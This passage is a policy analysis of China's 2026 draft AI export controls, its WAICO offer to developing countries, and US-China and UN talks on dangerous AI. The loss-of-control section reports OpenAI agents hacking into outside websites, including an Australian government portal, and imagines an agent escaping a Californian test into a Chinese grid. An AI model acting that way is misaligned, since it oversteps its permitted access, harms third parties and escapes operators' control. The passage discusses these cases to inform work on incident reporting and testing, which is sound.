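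The six banned items include tools that write and disguise malicious code, models trained on China's most sensitive "core data", and powerful agents for defence or core government systems. These bans mostly don't affect capacity building, since a health service, for example, doesn't need automated hacking tools.

The licensing rules come closer to it. They cover a model's weights, source code, architecture and training methods if it meets any one of three conditions, ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains:

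- its training took at least 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, safety or the number of calls from users

Training on "important data", which is less sensitive than core data, is a separate ground for control, although The Straits Times treated it and the size limit as a single ground.

On 20 October no released Chinese model met the first condition, and the largest had used about a fifth of the required computing power. Four models, including Kimi K3, met the second. The third is the most relevant to developing countries, because most of them want cheap and popular models from China, and such a model could enter the top ten by number of calls even if it is small and not especially capable.

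Suppose Tanzania's health ministry wants to use a Chinese model that falls under the licensing rules. The outcome depends largely on how the model reaches the ministry. The answers to questions from China's commerce ministry, which IT之家 reproduces, imply the following results.

| What happens | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Ministry staff use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface | No licence, because no technology leaves China |
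| The ministry downloads weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| The developer publishes the weights of a new model | Automatic licence, with export possible almost as soon as the company reports it |
| The developer runs the model on its own cloud in Tanzania | Counts as an export, but can qualify for an automatic licence |
| The developer installs the model on the ministry's own servers | Counts as an export and needs a licence |

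Tanzania's membership in WAICO could help in the last case. The commerce ministry promises "more facilitation and support" for technology exports that members need for capacity building, shared technology and joint rules. It also says most AI technology will remain free to export.

The draft therefore leaves the offer in place but favours access over ownership. The easiest routes are a service that runs in China, a data centre that a Chinese company builds and operates abroad, and weights that a Chinese company has published. The slowest route, in which the Tanzanian ministry keeps a restricted model under its own control, comes closest to what Yao means by co-building.

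Two smaller items in the draft are in tension with WAICO's expected work. The Chinese institute lists deepfake detection among the organisation's tasks, but the draft would require licences for the most accurate detectors and ban some that deal with data crossing China's borders. As Colville points out in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, the draft also restricts certain translation systems for languages spoken in China. Kazakh is one of those languages, and Kazakhstan is a founding member of WAICO. The restriction's technical limits would determine whether it affects a Kazakh translation project, but a country seeking AI in its own language might well ask about it.

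The promise of easier treatment for WAICO members is also in tension with the institute's description of China's open models as available to everyone "without geopolitical conditions". Once members get better terms than other countries, part of China's offer will depend on joining a Chinese-led organisation.

Chinese accounts differ on the draft's purpose. The ministry puts safety first and names non-state attackers as the danger. Analysts in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) stress that the controls keep core technology from leaving the country, while insisting that exchanges will continue. A commentary on HK01 describes a shift from fearing foreign chokeholds on technology to guarding China's own. These motives can coexist, since a ban on malware generators is plainly about safety, while a licence for new chip designs looks much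 more like protecting an industry.

Shivam (2026) warns in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that Indian businesses may face uncertainty over future releases and over running Chinese models commercially on their own machines. The early signs are fairly reassuring. Companies already have to register model exports, and a social media account linked to the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered open releases and foreign licences by 22 October. *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) reports that people abroad could use DeepSeek's models both before and after registration.

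Registration is not permission, though, and the government must still grant an automatic licence. Even if it does so within a day, it can later start asking questions. Final approval could come before the end of the year, according to a Reuters source cited by the Russian outlet CNews. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) noted on 20 November that the ministry had still not released all the details of the easier procedures.

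How China treats WAICO members is among the details that matter most to other governments. Membership will give Tanzania a benefit that ordinary customers cannot buy if its health ministry can get a restricted model for its own servers about as quickly as a Chinese company can put the same model on its own cloud in Dar es Salaam.

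## Talks on dangerous AI with the United States and at the United Nations

Cooperation on severe AI risks is mostly cooperation between rivals. China can train engineers in Tanzania without American agreement, but it cannot deal alone with an AI agent that escapes from an American laboratory, or expect Americans to take its word about what Chinese models can do. The two countries have to agree on thresholds, such as when a model's behaviour counts as a serious loss of control, and tell each other about incidents they would rather keep quiet. Each also needs some way to check that the other is keeping its promises.

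Cooperating on testing is especially awkward because learning how to test a model for a dangerous ability may indirectly help a developer build that ability, as Matt Sheehan points out in an interview for ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*. He still thinks the United States and China could safely share fairly high-level information about their tests.

### From Bletchley to Shenzhen

In 2023 China signed the Bletchley Declaration at the AI Safety Summit in the United Kingdom. The United States, the European Union and 25 other countries also signed, and the signatories promised to cooperate more closely on the risks of frontier AI, according to The Diplomat's *Striking a Balance* (2024).

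Bilateral talks with the United States took longer to arrange. Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China at the National Security Council under President Biden, told ChinaTalk that Beijing at first rebuffed the idea, partly out of anger over export controls, but later decided that talking had little downside. Officials from the two governments met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *A Few Thoughts on the First Sino*, the Americans worried about whether China would control dangerous AI as strictly as the United States, while most Chinese experts cared more about China's right to develop AI and the limits of American sanctions.

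That November, in Lima, the two presidents affirmed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), a second round of talks never reached the agenda after Donald Trump returned to office in early 2025. Gewirtz says Trump's officials mocked AI safety until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic briefed them on the abilities of its Mythos model.

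Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a government dialogue on AI. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks. The talks did not begin until September, in New York. Bessent leads for the United States and Vice-Premier He Lifeng for China. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that both also run the trade negotiations and that the commerce ministry places the AI dialogue under the same economic and trade mechanism.

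The two men meet often and can reach their presidents, but neither runs an agency that tests models. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models and define thresholds, support from the leaders "produces a channel rather than a process".

Xi visited Washington a few days after the New York talks. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh of the eight. The governments agreed to hold a China-US AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House described the same deal but wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese text has "AI". Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents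 would be serious enough for the channel.

The negotiators ran short of time and left the details for November, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. Yuyuan Tantian wanted the next round to settle what counts as a major risk, which incidents each side must report and how fast, and what happens if one side fails to report. Bessent described a looser arrangement. In EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), he says that either side should be able to send a prompt warning, which would leave each government free not to send one.

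The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported on 11 November that Bessent also expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposed that they go further and discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep a person involved in every major military operation. That would extend the Lima statement well beyond nuclear weapons, but no written statement from the meeting contains such an agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent AI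 security risks and keep AI under human control. This is compatible with Bessent's account but much more general.

The two governments set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網. Trump and Xi expected to meet in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

| Commitment | Agreed threshold | Incident reporting | Check on compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | None | None | None |
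| Lima, 2024 | People decide on any use of nuclear weapons | None | None |
| Washington, September 2026 | None published | A channel, without public rules for its use | None announced |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 (Bessent's account) | A person takes part in any "major" military operation, with "major" undefined | None announced | None announced |

### Why China prefers the United Nations

China says the UN should play the main role in governing AI. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun repeated this position on 15 September 2026, when reporters asked about American researchers who had warned that AI could kill everyone. According to ETV Bharat, Guo called AI a shared asset of humanity and said that "no single country or enterprise can develop effective solutions on its own". Guo also wanted governments to strengthen safeguards promptly to keep AI under control.

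The ministry was much less accommodating about slowing AI development, dismissing American technology leaders' calls to pace it as "fear-mongering", according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. Trump had also rejected the warnings, calling them a scam and saying that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Unlike the United States, however, China also called for global rules.

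According to AI Safety in China, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants more countries involved because AI governance must include the Global South and should not become a closed club of a few technological powers. Cai's condition for talks between China and the United States is reciprocity. The two sides could exchange incident reports and testing methods, but China would not accept "being folded passively" into review systems that the United States had defined alone.

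The UN already has a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, but a global agreement on dangerous AI would mean little without the United States, which builds most of the strongest models. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. He had also told Fox News that both he and Xi wanted regulation, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The two remarks are consistent if Trump objects more to international bodies than to regulation itself. In that case, a bilateral deal is more likely than a global one.

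Neither China nor the United States signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The Next Web reported that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the pledge, which covers outside testing and shared alerts about serious incidents. A preference for working through the UN does not fully explain China's absence, since China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which was not a UN document.

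### The World Internet Conference proposal

The most detailed Chinese-backed plan for a UN system is the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, published in November 2025. An expert programme led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge produced it. Its contributors include people from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent, CAICT, the University of Southampton and Sri Lanka's computer emergency team, but the writing group came from the conference's staff and Chinese research institutions.

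The experts list familiar technical weaknesses, such as opaque and fragile models, along with attacks, deepfakes and failures that spread between power, transport and finance. Documented AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024, though some of the rise may reflect closer reporting. The experts also complain that some countries use export controls for strategic advantage, which makes others less willing to cooperate. According to AI Safety in China, the most extreme risks they list are help with CBRN weapons and missiles, loss of control as AI approaches superintelligence, and danger to "even human survival".

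They propose that countries first agree on which uncontrollable risks threaten humanity and jointly restrict the use of AI in sensitive weapons fields. Shared testing tools would support early warning across borders. If the tests revealed a catastrophic risk, governments would activate an emergency protocol that could suspend an experiment or stop a model's deployment.

The emergency protocol is the boldest part of the plan and the hardest to imagine in use. If a test suggested that an unreleased American model could help amateurs make a pathogen, somebody would need access to the model, authority to declare an emergency, and the power to make the laboratory stop. If the decision went to the UN Security Council, the United States could veto it, and China could do the same if the model were Chinese. The two governments would therefore have to consent in advance, which they would need to negotiate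 in the bilateral talks.

The plan is also not Chinese government policy. The experts have good access to China's main AI regulator, the CAC, because it organises the World Internet Conference. But official accounts of the 2025 opening and plenary sessions hardly mentioned AI and did not discuss its safety, and AI Safety in China concludes that experts rather than political leaders were driving the discussion of AI safety there. Xi's remarks in 2026 suggest that the leaders have since moved closer to the experts' position on human control, though not on emergency powers for the UN.

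### Misuse by third parties

When Bessent first described the talks, in May, he said they were about keeping powerful models from "non-state actors" such as terrorists and criminal groups. According to Fudan University, this is an attractive place to begin because it gives the two governments a common enemy and does not restrain either one's own use of AI.

Sheehan doubted that the two countries feared non-state attackers equally. He told ChinaTalk that Americans think quickly of foreign terrorists with bioweapons, while Chinese officials worry more about the United States. Gewirtz disagreed, arguing that the Communist Party plans obsessively for the worst case and was less concerned because of its assumptions about AI, which could change. Later events support Gewirtz, at least on cyberattacks. In October the Chinese commerce ministry cited non-state attackers as a reason for its proposed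 export controls.

Open-weight models are a bigger obstacle. Keeping a powerful model from criminals means that nobody can publish its weights, but publishing weights is how most leading Chinese companies compete and is much of what China offers developing countries. Cai wants cooperation on cyberattacks and AI-enabled fraud but warns against using security to justify restrictions on open-source models. Bessent said in November that America's lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

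Cooperating on software repairs avoids most of this dispute. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* surveyed specialists in US-China relations and people involved in Track II talks (unofficial meetings between experts). The US-China specialists gave only two topics a better than even chance of a productive dialogue: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix security flaws in open-source software. American and Chinese companies run much of the same open-source code, so each country benefits when the other finds and fixes a flaw. A government that finds one may prefer to keep it secret and use it for spying, but a joint effort to repair a short list of widely used programs looks achievable, and outsiders could check whether the repairs had been made.

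### Loss of control

Neither China nor the United States gains if an AI agent stops obeying its operators. In May, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a prominent foreign policy think tank, warned that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological, financial and social crises, and argued that only these two countries have the resources to lead an effective global response. By September, the planned hotline was meant to help them reach a common view of out-of-control agents, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話* (2026).

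The near-term danger is a misunderstanding. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University points out that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an article in which Christopher LaRoche makes the same point about the OpenAI agents that hacked into outside websites. If the agents had entered sensitive Chinese systems, it is unclear how Washington would have convinced Beijing that the United States was not attacking.

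If an AI agent escaped from a test in California and entered the network of a Chinese electricity company, Chinese engineers would see what looked like skilled intruders coming from American servers. To be useful, an alert would have to reach them within hours and include which systems the agent had entered, what it was trying to do and how to shut it out. Beijing would then have to decide whether to believe the alert. The laboratory's logs would be the best proof of an accident, but sharing them would also let a rival see how capable the unreleased model was.

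The American government also has to know about the escape before it can warn anyone, so the channel depends on laboratories reporting quickly to their own authorities. A channel between two governments does not help anyone else. OpenAI's agents entered an Australian government data portal, among other sites, which gives some practical support to China's argument for wider participation.

Testing is the other natural subject for talks, since a good test might catch such an agent before it escapes. In May, Sheehan judged that Chinese laboratories' tests for frontier risks were far below the American level. He saw this as a reason for exchanges, because the United States is safer if Chinese developers discover what their models can do. Xiao also favours technical exchanges on evaluation and joint exercises, but calls a sweeping framework for cooperation unrealistic. Kyle Chan of the Brookings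 Institution thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely" in the foreseeable future.

None of these proposals requires a treaty. An incident channel with a written definition of an incident, a named office at each end and a reporting deadline would improve on what existed in early 2026. The two governments could also test the channel with drills, without showing each other any AI models.

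A related problem with military AI is that people can keep formal control but stop exercising it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under pressure may come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments clearly define which decisions belong to people. Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, would build on the Lima statement by bringing in Britain, France and Russia and working out detailed red lines. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. Bessent's phrase "human being involved" is much less specific than the red lines Sun wants, since it would also cover an officer who approves a machine's recommendation after two seconds.

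### Systemic risk

Sun suggests that the two countries also discuss AI's effects on employment and society. These talks would be easy to arrange because neither side would have to reveal secrets, but there is less for the two countries to do together on this subject. China can retrain its own office workers whatever the United States does, and if it failed to, that would not endanger Americans in the way an escaped AI agent might. Comparing data on job losses would take little effort, with no need for a hotline or a summit, and would probably be useful.

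Agreement becomes harder when "systemic" refers to political order, as it sometimes does in Chinese texts. Cai proposes exchanges on detecting deepfakes and tracing where content came from. Both governments could use the same detection tools, but they would soon disagree about which content to remove.

China's complaint about chip supplies is even harder to resolve. Chinese safety documents treat supply cut-offs as a risk, but US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said export controls were not on the agenda when the two sides discussed AI in New York. Fudan University, by contrast, calls chips the "most practically consequential and readily verifiable test" of sincerity in the dialogue.

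Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks Beijing will not negotiate on AI safety in good faith. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire recommends a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure through export controls. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA Group expects that approach to backfire. In Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*, Triolo argues that describing Chinese progress as dependent on theft and loopholes will make technical talks harder.

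In November, Washington tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Xi nevertheless met Trump at the airport with a hug, and the two sides promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Pressure on chips evidently did not stop the leaders from talking. But this only partly tests Triolo's warning, which was about the engineers and officials who would have to show each other how they test their models, and who have much less to gain from a warm greeting between leaders.
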